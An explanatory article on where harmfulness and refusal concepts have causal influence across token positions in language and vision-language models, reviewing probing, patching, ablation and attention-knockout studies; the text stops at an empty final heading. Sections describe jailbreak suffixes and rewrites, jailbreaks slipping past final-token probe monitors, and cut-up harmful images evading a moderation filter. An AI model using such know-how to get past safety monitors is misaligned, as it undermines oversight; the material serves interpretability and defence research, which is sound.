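# Where in the input sequence a safety-relevant concept has its causal influence

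## Token positions and what it means for a concept to sit at one

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes its input as a sequence of small units called tokens and computes a separate internal state for each one. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and safety researchers look inside them for the concepts this behaviour depends on, such as harmfulness, refusal, hazard and deception. A concept might have its effect at the dangerous word itself, at the end of the request, in the fixed formatting just before the answer, or at many positions together. Studies that report a concept's location do not all mean the same thing by it, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

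### Tokens and the grid of hidden states

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to *Key Concepts*, part of Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, the Qwen tokenizer splits " tokenization" into " token", which includes the space, and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token covers three or four characters. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries. Three are control tokens, which mark the end of a document and the start and end of a turn in a conversation, and the rest stand for pieces of text. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training.

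Images occupy positions in the same sequence as text. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and produces one vector per patch, called a visual token. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, studied three such models, which use up to 1,280, 1,792 and 256 visual tokens per image. A question like "Can I cross now?" adds only about five tokens, so in a prompt with a picture, most positions usually hold visual tokens.

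These models typically use the decoder transformer design, which passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. InternVL3-8B has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 64. Every layer updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or in many papers the residual stream at that point. The hidden states form a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. In a 28-layer model, a 15-token prompt therefore produces 420 hidden states before the model starts generating an answer.

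Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update of one layer in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here hₗ stands for the hidden states of all positions after layer l. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. If the vector six tokens after the word "bomb" contains information about that word, attention in some layer moved it there.

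In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". To update "please", attention compares that position's query vector with the key vector at each of the three positions, which gives similarity scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. After rescaling, the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one: 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. Attention then uses the weights to average the three positions' value vectors and adds the result at "please", so only about a quarter of what it adds comes from "please" itself. A real model does this many times in parallel in each layer, so a token's hidden state in a late layer may have little to do with that token.

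In a decoder transformer, a causal mask sets each position's attention weights on later positions to zero, so information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. For example, "order" can use information from "refund" but not from "please". After the last layer, the model scores each candidate for the next token by comparing the vector at the final position with a learned vector for each vocabulary entry. The chosen token is added to the sequence as a new position, and the process repeats.

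### One prompt, fifteen positions

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, like any other text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template wraps each message in control tokens and ends the sequence with a short header that opens the assistant's turn. Without that header, the model may continue writing the user's message.

The table shows the prompt "How to make a bomb at home" in the Qwen3 models' template. The prompt is an example from *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), with "at home" added so that the harmful word and the end of the request fall on different tokens.

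| Position | Token | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a turn | opening of the template |
| 2 | "user" | opening of the template |
| 3 | line break | opening of the template |
| 4 | "How" | instruction |
| 5 | " to" | instruction |
| 6 | " make" | instruction |
| 7 | " a" | instruction |
| 8 | " bomb" | instruction: the harmful word |
| 9 | " at" | instruction |
| 10 | " home" | last instruction token |
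| 11 | marker that closes a turn | template token |
| 12 | line break | template token |
| 13 | marker that opens a turn | template token, assistant header |
| 14 | "assistant" | template token, assistant header |
| 15 | line break | template token and final input token |

Papers use different names for positions 11 to 15. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call them post-instruction tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, while Leong and colleagues call them the template region. The tokens also differ between models. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on Mistral-7B whose templates mark the user's turn with different tokens, and in Llama-3 the final input token is a double line break. "Final input token" refers to whichever token comes last in the input, so a finding about the word "assistant" in one model may have no exact counterpart in another.

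If we replace "bomb" with "cake" and change nothing else, positions 1 to 7 have exactly the same hidden states in both prompts, at every layer, because of the causal mask. No classifier could use those positions to tell the two prompts apart. Even the state at "make", the word just before "bomb", cannot depend on the word that follows. Leong and colleagues likewise leave the opening of the template out of their analysis because it comes before the instruction and so contains no information about it.

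The mask also limits what the harmful word's own position can contain. If the user had written "How to make a bomb in a video game", the state at "bomb" would be the same as before, since the words that change the meaning come later. Only positions from the last instruction token onward can contain a judgement of the whole request. The limit is clearer when an image comes before the request. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues use this order, with pairs in which the image and the request are each harmless alone and only the combination is unsafe. The visual tokens can contain the fact that a traffic light is red, but not the judgement that crossing now is dangerous, because the question comes later.

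### Readable, used, sufficient

"Harmfulness sits at position 10" can mean that the concept is readable from the hidden state at that position. To test this, a researcher collects the hidden states there for many harmful and harmless requests and trains a small classifier to separate them. If the classifier succeeds on new requests, the hidden states contain information about harmfulness in some form.

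It can also mean that the model's output depends on the state at position 10. Researchers test this by running the "bomb" prompt, overwriting the state at position 10 with the one from the "cake" prompt, and checking whether the refusal weakens. Or it can mean that the "bomb" state at position 10 is sufficient to cause a refusal. To test this, they run the "cake" prompt, insert the "bomb" state at position 10 alone, and check whether the model refuses. They call both methods activation patching.

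In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a pair of logic gates to show that the result of one transplant does not imply the result of the other. Their argument also applies to positions. Suppose a model refuses only if it finds both an act of making and a weapon, and compare "How to make a bomb" with "How to read a book". Overwriting the state at either "make" or "bomb" in the harmful run ends the refusal, so the model uses both. Inserting either state alone into the harmless run does not cause a refusal, because the model then finds only one of the two concepts, so neither is sufficient.

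If the model instead keeps copies of its harmfulness judgement at positions 10 and 14, and either copy can trigger a refusal, then each is sufficient but deleting just one changes nothing. A researcher who only deletes one copy at a time would conclude that neither matters. Real models show a milder form of this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when an experiment disables others, and cite work in which the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, making the disabled part appear less than a third as important as it is.

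A classifier can also read a concept from part of a hidden state that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this in the final input token's hidden state after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in a task where the prompt told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They expressed the state in terms of 16,384 features and ranked these by their alignment with a truth classifier and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-16 lists had two features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the classifier weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the shared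 and classifier-only features narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5 percent, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the difference.

### Why a position needs a layer

Before the first layer, the "bomb" and "cake" prompts differ only at position 8. Overwriting the vector there turns one prompt into the other, so position 8 is completely sufficient. After the last layer, the model computes the next token only from the vector at position 15, so that position is completely sufficient and the other fourteen are irrelevant. Both facts can be known without an experiment, and they hold for any decoder transformer and any concept introduced by changing one word.

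"Refusal sits at the final input token" is therefore trivially true at the top layers and false at the bottom ones, so the claim means little without a layer. A late hidden state already contains information that attention moved there from earlier positions, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress for patching in general. Experiments can show up to which layer the information stays at the word, which positions it passes through, and how early the final input token has all the information needed for refusal.

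A concept is *localized* at a given layer if one position, or a small known group of positions, accounts for nearly all of its effect on the output. In the running example, harmfulness would be localized in the middle layers if swapping the state at position 10 in those layers changed the output about as much as swapping the states at all fifteen positions.

A concept is *spread* if no small group of positions carries its causal influence. Many positions may each contribute a part, or several may each hold a full copy. Deleting positions one at a time has little effect in either case. Inserting them one at a time distinguishes the two, because only a full copy works alone.

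A *relayed* concept is localized at each stage, but its location moves along the input sequence from layer to layer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues report the clearest case. In their models, the changed word or image region determines the safety verdict in early layers, the text after it does so in middle layers, and from a certain layer on, the final input token is enough to determine it. The middle stage covers a stretch of text, so a relayed concept need not sit at a single token at each stage. An experimenter would call such a concept localized after looking at one layer, but spread after averaging over all layers.

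### Probes, directions and monitors

The small classifier in the readability test is a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a total above some threshold counts as a detection. To compute a direction, Arditi and colleagues average the hidden states of harmful requests at one position and layer, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from "harmless" toward "harmful", and an experimenter can add it to a hidden state or remove it to see how the model's behavior changes.

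Each combination of position and layer has its own such vector. Five template tokens and 28 layers would give 140 candidates, and Arditi and colleagues would keep the one that best controls refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal may not fully capture how a model represents it, as other structures may also contribute.

The position can even change which concept the probe or direction picks up. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked at requests where harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as harmful requests that the model accepts. These grouped with other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but with other accepted requests at the last token of the whole prompt. Probes at positions 10 and 15 of the running example could therefore give opposite answers about the same prompt and both be correct,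 the first about harmfulness and the second about refusal.

This matters because companies have begun to run probes on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes in Gemini. The probes add very little computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. But the harmful passage may be a small part of a prompt that is many thousands of tokens long, and the monitor has to turn the hidden states from all those tokens into one decision.

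A monitor that reads only the final input token can work only if the model has relayed the relevant information to that token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this in three models using jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get it past the model's safety training. The final-token probe missed many of them, but the same probe detected the original request at the request's own tokens in every missed prompt where Doda could locate it. Taking the highest score across all positions flagged every jailbreak, but also every benign test prompt. Causal masking probably contributes to these false positives, because the state at an alarming word cannot reflect the harmless words that come after it.

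## Removing words or image patches from the input

The simplest way to find out which parts of an input matter is to remove one and run the model again. If "How to make a bomb at home" leads to a refusal and the same prompt without "bomb" does not, the refusal depended on that word. The test needs no access to hidden states, so outsiders can run it on commercial models. But removing "bomb" before the first layer also removes everything that attention would later have copied from it to other positions. The test can therefore show where a concept enters the model, but not which position holds it in a later layer.

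### What to put in the gap

Deleting "bomb" from "How to make a bomb at home" leaves "How to make a at home", which is no longer a coherent request. If the model stops refusing, the cause may be the removal of the dangerous concept or the loss of a coherent request. Deletion also moves every later token one position earlier, and models are sensitive to token order.

Researchers therefore usually put something in place of what they remove. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a study of causal methods in language-model security, uses a padding token, a filler that developers normally add to bring texts to equal length. This keeps the other tokens in place, but the model may react to the padding token itself, which is unusual in the middle of a sentence. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) uses a synonym without harmful associations. This keeps the sentence normal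 but preserves most of the word's meaning, so it mainly tests the effect of the wording.

For images, the usual filler is an average visual token. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, averaged the visual tokens of 50,000 photographs and replaced each token they wanted to remove with the result. Visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a text filler would be unlike anything the model normally receives from an image. The average has a normal norm for a visual token and carries no information about the particular image.

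Replacing a token does some damage whatever the token contained, so experimenters measure that damage by replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Vision-language models need a second control because they can name an object from context alone, such as a mouse when the image shows only a keyboard. Neo and colleagues therefore kept only the 4,318 images in which the model named the object before it was covered with noise but not after.

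### Single words in refused prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters on harmless prompts that the models wrongly refuse. They deleted each word in turn, and each pair of neighbouring words, and measured how far the hidden state just before the answer moved along a direction linked to refusal. Then they restored the prompt and replaced only the word whose deletion had moved the hidden state most. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word whose deletion had moved the hidden state little along that direction changed refusals by at most 2 points.

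Some of this drop probably came from changes in meaning. A separate language model classified only 61 percent of the edited prompts as still making the same request, and refusals within that group fell by 2 to 16 points. In 57 other prompts, the deletion search had picked out a phrase such as "without getting caught". Deleting that phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, but it also clearly changed the user's request.

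In harmful prompts, the search usually found the word that names the harm. Replacing it lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, so most refusals remained. For a quarter of these prompts, no harmless synonym existed.

The search also has trouble with words whose danger depends on the rest of the sentence. In a benchmark that pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, it picked out "kill" in both, although the difference between them lies in the surrounding words. The hidden states just before the answer did separate the safe prompts from the unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998.

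Zhang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding an unrelated harmful word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Adding the word at the end of the prompt raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. Adding it in the middle raised them by 0 to 21 points, and the increase was smaller than at the end in every model.

### Single tokens in jailbreaks

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model doesn't refuse, so researchers can remove tokens to find which ones prevent the refusal. Zhao, Li and Sun compared two families of attack on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, a search algorithm finds a string of tokens, often gibberish, that gets the model to comply when appended to the request. In the second, a language model rewrites the request as fluent text.

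Researchers replaced each token of each prompt in turn with the padding token, and another model judged whether the new output was still harmful. An attack counted as broken if at least one replacement made the output harmless. By this measure, the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 100 percent to between 24 and 30 percent. Fluent rewrites still succeeded in 64 to 72 percent of cases.

They also gave each token a causal score by replacing it with padding in the successful jailbreaks that contained it and measuring the share that then failed. In LLaMA2-7B, the highest scores were nearly 0.7 for optimized suffixes and at most 0.15 for fluent rewrites. An optimized suffix seems to depend on its exact tokens, so replacing even one can make the jailbreak fail.

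The highest-scoring tokens include parts of the template marker that closes the user's instruction. The attacker did not write this marker, and replacing it damages the format of the conversation, which may explain part of the high scores. It cannot explain them fully, because the fluent attacks presumably passed through the same template, and none of their tokens scored above 0.15.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Zhao, Li and Sun conclude that fluent attacks work through their overall meaning, with the effect spread over many tokens. But single removals would also give low scores if the prompt made its persuasive point twice. The scores also don't distinguish refusals from harmless answers. If padding replaces the dangerous word itself, the model may simply answer what is now a harmless question, and the judge records a broken attack even though the model never refused.

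### Stripping the chat template

Removing template tokens changes how often models refuse, even though these tokens contain no words from the user. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a study of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Distillation on harmless instructions made three small models more willing to help with harmful requests, especially when the training examples used the chat template. The researchers removed different parts of the template at test time to see whether one part was responsible.

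The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench test set that each model complied with, before and after distillation with the chat template.

| Model | Full template | No start and end tokens | No role tags | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 → 39.8 | 16.4 → 25.8 | 22.3 → 24.8 | 35.7 → 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 → 19.6 | 15.7 → 23.4 | 17.8 → 26.0 | 14.5 → 17.0 |
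| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 → 30.8 | 32.4 → 38.4 | 48.8 → 45.8 | 32.1 → 32.8 |

If the role tags ("user" and "assistant") caused the loss of safety, removing them should close the gap between the two numbers in a cell. Removing them nearly closes the gap in Llama, but in Gemma it stays at 8 points. In Qwen the gap disappears, but only because the original model becomes much less safe without the tags. Removing the start and end tokens narrows the gap in Llama and Qwen and barely changes it in Gemma. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that no single component explains the loss across the three families.

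The results before distillation are better evidence about the template itself. The original Llama model complied with 12 percent of harmful requests in the full template and 36 percent without any template, while Gemma hardly changed. Qwen complied more often when only the role tags were missing (49 percent) than when the whole template was missing (32 percent), so part of the effect must come from the odd format rather than from anything the missing tokens contained. Removing template tokens cannot show whether they encode a judgement of the request or only signal the kind of conversation in which the model learned to refuse. The patching experiments covered later test their causal role more directly.

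### Objects, their neighbours and the rest of the picture

In a vision-language model, a separate network called the vision encoder turns the picture into visual tokens. The encoder normally has no causal mask, which lets each patch exchange information with every other patch before the language model starts, so the token for a patch of sky might contain information about a car at the bottom of the picture. Neo and colleagues considered whether information about an object stays in the tokens where the object appears, or whether the model relies on a few background tokens that summarize the whole image.

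One experiment used LLaVA 1.5, which represents each image with 576 visual tokens, and tested small objects covering 2 to 4 percent of the picture. Replacing an object's own tokens, about 13 on average, eliminated a third of the correctly mentioned objects from the model's descriptions. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well, about 33 in total, raised this to 72 percent, while replacing 40 random tokens eliminated 2 percent.

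A stronger comparison used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the correct answer. Replacing the 40 tokens it ranked highest removed 49 percent. But replacing only 20 of these tokens harmed the descriptions as much as replacing the object's own tokens. The information was therefore concentrated around the object, and choosing tokens by location clearly beat the gradient ranking only when the selection included the margin.

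Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on the newer InternVL3.5. They used software to erase each object and fill in a plausible background, instead of covering the object with noise, then kept images in which the models no longer reported the object. The table shows how often each model included the object when asked to list everything in the picture.

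| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Highest gradients, similar number | 44.0% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Random, similar number | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

When the models had to draw a box around the object instead, replacing its tokens lowered their success rates from 35, 47 and 73 percent to 6, 7 and 11 percent.

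The information is spread across the object's tokens. Replacing all but the outermost ring of them lowered performance on the listing task by at most 3 points. Shuffling the object's tokens among themselves also made almost no difference on that task.

Removing an object from only one part of the input can greatly understate its influence. InternVL3.5 receives each picture both as a small overview and as detailed tiles, so an object appears in two sets of tokens. Replacing the object in the overview alone lowered listing accuracy by 9.5 points, and replacing it in the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6, but replacing it in both lowered it by 50. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the two views complementary because the overview matters more for position and the tiles help with small objects. For naming the object, however, either view seems nearly enough on its own.

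Hazards often depend on where things are relative to each other, as when a child is close to a pool. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested such spatial relations using pictures of two objects and questions with four possible answers, such as "left of" or "behind". In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replacing the tokens of one object lowered the model's success at drawing a box around it from 85 to 20 percent, but lowered its accuracy on the relation only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well lowered relation accuracy to 89.7 percent, compared with 94.5 percent when the same number of random tokens were replaced.

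Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs only a rough layout to judge a relation. The evidence comes mostly from Qwen, because LLaVA-1.5 7B answered the relation questions at chance level even with the full image. A simpler explanation may be that the model inferred the object's position from the block of identical average vectors, which is conspicuous and sits exactly where the object was.

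None of these image experiments asked about danger. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' edited pictures, covered later, do.

### Do some patches store the whole image?

The idea that background tokens summarize the image comes from work on vision encoders. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts that Darcet and colleagues found in 2024 that encoders produce a few unusually long vectors, often in plain areas such as an empty wall. These vectors contained information about the whole image, and Darcet and colleagues interpreted them as a kind of working memory, like the registers in a computer's processor, which led to the name "register tokens". The 2025 paper traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons and could move them to other places in the image by activating those neurons there. The location of such a vector may therefore have little to do with what the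 image shows at that spot.

Removing register tokens had almost no effect on how well vision-language models identified objects, which suggests that the models don't get their knowledge of objects mainly from these tokens. Neo and colleagues replaced all tokens whose vectors were more than two standard deviations longer than average, about three per image. LLaVA 1.5 lost 5 percent of the objects in its descriptions and none in its answers to yes-or-no questions. In the 2026 replication (the last row of the table above), accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, and in two of the three models it rose slightly.

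*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) studies DINOv2, an image encoder that can include four extra tokens trained as registers. Removing one register had little effect, but removing more brought the abnormal signals back into the attention maps, in a similar way across images. This suggests another explanation, that registers absorb noise and keep the computation stable without storing the content of a particular image.

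Patches outside an object can also help the model name it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically removed individual image tokens in LLaVA models and found that some of those that contributed to naming the main object lay outside it. Removing many of the tokens that received a lot of attention made no difference. The evidence best supports the view that information about an object is in its own patches and those around them, with a little elsewhere. However, all these tests concern single objects. A property of the whole scene, such as a violent atmosphere, would more plausibly be stored in a summary token, and the register removals did not test for such a property.

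### Hazards that belong to no single patch

A removal test assumes that removing some piece of the input changes the result. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* that a model can learn something about a harmful image from pieces that mostly look harmless on their own. They used 20 violent or sexual images, all of which OpenAI's moderation system flagged when they were whole. When they cut each image into an 8-by-8 grid, the system flagged only 9 percent of the pieces.

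They discarded the flagged pieces and trained vision-language models on the rest, one piece at a time, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The labels were deliberately arbitrary. In one version, violent images were labeled "safe" and sexual ones "unsafe". After training, the models tended to prefer the assigned label both for the complete image, which they had not been trained on, and for a written description of it.

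The result with descriptions is stronger evidence because a description shares no pixels with the training data, while a model could label the complete image correctly just by recognizing a piece of it. In a related experiment with harmless pictures and made-up identification codes, Zhou and colleagues also removed the pieces that a model could already identify. Models trained on the remaining ambiguous pieces still did better than chance.

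The effect fluctuated during training and appeared only at some learning rates. The measure was also lenient, because it recorded how highly a model ranked the right label, not whether the model produced it in an answer. The models combined the pieces in their weights over many training steps, so the study does not show how hidden states combine patches within a single prompt. An unflagged piece may still be harmful, because a moderation system may be bad at judging tiny crops. Either way, most of the harmful image gets through a filter that checks one piece at a time.

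### Scanning an input piece by piece

A monitor could classify each piece of an input separately, as the moderation system did with the cut-up images, but this misses any danger that only a combination creates, such as the act of making combined with a weapon. It could instead remove each piece in turn and check whether the model's behaviour changes. That catches the combination but misses anything the input contains twice, like the objects in InternVL3.5's two views.

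Removing pieces in pairs would reveal such copies, but it takes far more runs of the model. For an image with 1,280 visual tokens, removing each token on its own takes 1,280 runs, and removing every possible pair takes more than 800,000.

Zhao, Li and Sun built a detector of the second kind for text. It replaces each token in turn, measures how much the model's scores for its first output token change, and passes summary statistics such as the mean and range to a small classifier. They evaluated it using F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on fluent rewrites. On the optimized suffixes, where single tokens matter most, it scored between 0.43 and 0.60, below the 0.67 that flagging every prompt would score on an evenly balanced test set. They suggest that summary statistics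 over whole prompts of varying length can hide the few tokens that matter.

The scan took about 3 to 4 seconds per prompt. A classifier that used hidden states from a single ordinary run took a tenth of a second or less and scored at least 0.98 on the same suffix attacks.

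## Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout leaves a word such as "bomb" in the prompt but stops chosen positions from attending to it, whereas deleting the word takes it away from every position at once. An experimenter can use knockout to test whether the final input token gets its information about "bomb" directly from the word's position or through positions in between.

### How a knockout works

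The experimenter chooses one or more reading positions, the source positions that those positions can no longer attend to, and a window of layers where the block applies. In "How to make a bomb at home", the reading position could be 15 (the final input token), the source position could be 8 ("bomb"), and the window could be layers 10 to 14.

In each of those layers, the experimenter sets the blocked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the source position receives no weight. The causal mask excludes later positions in the same way.

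Suppose the reading position would normally give three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the first sets its weight to 0 and rescales the other two to sum to one, so they become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The block removes the first position's contribution and also doubles the weights of the other two, and either change can affect the output.

Everything else runs as usual. Positions 9 to 14 can still attend to "bomb", and position 15 can attend to those positions. Position 15 can also attend directly to "bomb" before layer 10 and after layer 14. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They call the transfer in earlier layers "information leakage" and block several neighbouring layers at once to reduce it.

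### How a fact reaches the last token

Geva and colleagues used the method to study how models recall facts. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested GPT-2, with 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

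Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the relation words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject, and this order held whichever came first in the sentence.

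Before the transfer, the last token of the subject ("Music") accumulates information about the whole subject. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary entries for its hidden state are related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLP updates at this position reduced that share by about 88 percent in GPT-2, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, reports that in Qwen-based models early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the same position. The position seems to generalize better across models than the component that contributes most there.

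Geva and colleagues also checked how often the vector that attention adds at the last token already pointed to the model's final answer in at least one layer. In GPT-2 it did so for 68 percent of prompts, and for 30 percent when attention to the subject was blocked. The figure was 44 percent when the last token could attend only to itself and the last subject token, so those two positions account for much of the transfer but not all of it.

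In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Mamba models, which don't use ordinary attention. A Mamba layer passes information forward in a running state, but its equations can be rewritten as weights between pairs of positions, which let the researchers set individual weights to zero. They used 672 facts that all their main models recalled correctly. Preventing the last token from receiving information from the subject did the most harm in the later middle layers, as in GPT-2. But GPT-2 depended on the relation words mainly in the earliest layers, and the Mamba models in the later ones.

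They also varied the window, which is the number of consecutive layers where attention is blocked. Blocking one layer may have little effect if information moves between positions in several layers, while blocking many layers makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Their standard window of nine layers covered 37.5 percent of the layers in the smallest models, which made those models look unusually sensitive to blocking.

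The route can also change with the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" When the model answered "Paris" from memory, blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" in the later layers raised the probability of "Paris", and blocking its attention to the first "France" lowered it. When the researchers added a sentence with the correct capital, the model copied "Paris" from that sentence instead of extracting it from the subject. Knockouts on one kind of prompt may therefore identify a route that the model doesn't use on another.

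### Image content in the tokens of the request

In a typical vision-language prompt, the request follows the image, so the request tokens can collect information from the image tokens before the answer begins. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) tested how much they collect by giving 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the request "describe the image". The request tokens made up less than 5 percent of the sequence but received over 60 percent of the attention from the answer tokens.

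The researchers measured the damage from a block by having GPT-4 list the objects in the model's normal description and in its description under the block. They compared the two lists using F1, which combines the share of objects in the first list that also appeared in the second with the share of objects in the second that also appeared in the first. Even blocks that did almost no harm scored only about 0.8, because GPT-4 did not always identify the same objects in similar descriptions.

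When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the F1 score was 0.4. The descriptions still mentioned the main objects but not the details. One included a cat in a sink, for example, but not the tap or the toothpaste beside it. All the image content in these descriptions must have passed through the text that came before the answer.

Blocking attention from the request's tokens to the visual tokens instead reduced F1 to 0, although the generated tokens could still attend to every visual token. The much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same trends. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request's tokens hold an essential summary of the image, while details reach the generated tokens directly from the visual tokens.

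Most of the transfer happened in the middle layers. InternVL2 scored between 0.75 and 0.81 when it could access the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. LLaVA-1.5 needed access in about half of its layers.

The researchers also reused the hidden states of "describe the image" to answer yes-or-no questions about the same picture. Accuracy was 61 percent with the request's tokens alone and 85 percent with the full image. Adding the 5 percent of visual tokens that had received the most attention to the request's tokens raised accuracy to 81 percent, so a small selection can work well if it includes both kinds of token.

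### Models that pass an image through one token

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found models in which a single token carries much of the information from the image to the text. Many vision-language models place a special end-of-image token between the two. The researchers blocked all text tokens from attending to this token, or to the visual tokens before it, and tested the models on 2,000 examples per task.

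The table gives scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on Flickr30k, where models write captions. Higher scores are better on both. Blocking the visual tokens left the end-of-image token accessible.

| Model | VQAv2: no block | End-of-image token blocked | Visual tokens blocked | Flickr30k: no block | End-of-image token blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
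| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking the end-of-image token reduced performance more than blocking all the visual tokens before it. Blocking the end-of-image token also cut the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon's caption score from 0.41 to 0.01. Emu3's captions depended most on this token, but its answers to questions depended more on the visual tokens. Blocking the end-of-image token barely reduced the performance of the other four models.

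Serra and colleagues confirmed the result by activation patching. They took the hidden state at the end-of-image token from a run on a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run on a picture of another. Chameleon then favoured the inserted animal in about 90 percent of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75 percent. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on both images and text from the start and can generate both. The other four build on language models already trained on text. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images, so that ability alone does not produce a gateway. Serra and colleagues suggest that a gateway results from a combination of training on both kinds of data from scratch, learning to generate images, and using an image encoder that captures local visual features more than meaning. Only two of the model families have a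 gateway, so the experiments can't separate these possible causes.

Training can also remove a gateway. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 15,000 examples while blocking text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. The models then performed nearly as well as normal under the block, so the image content was now taking other routes. Fine-tuning on the same data without the block left the gateway in place.

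### When a block changes nothing

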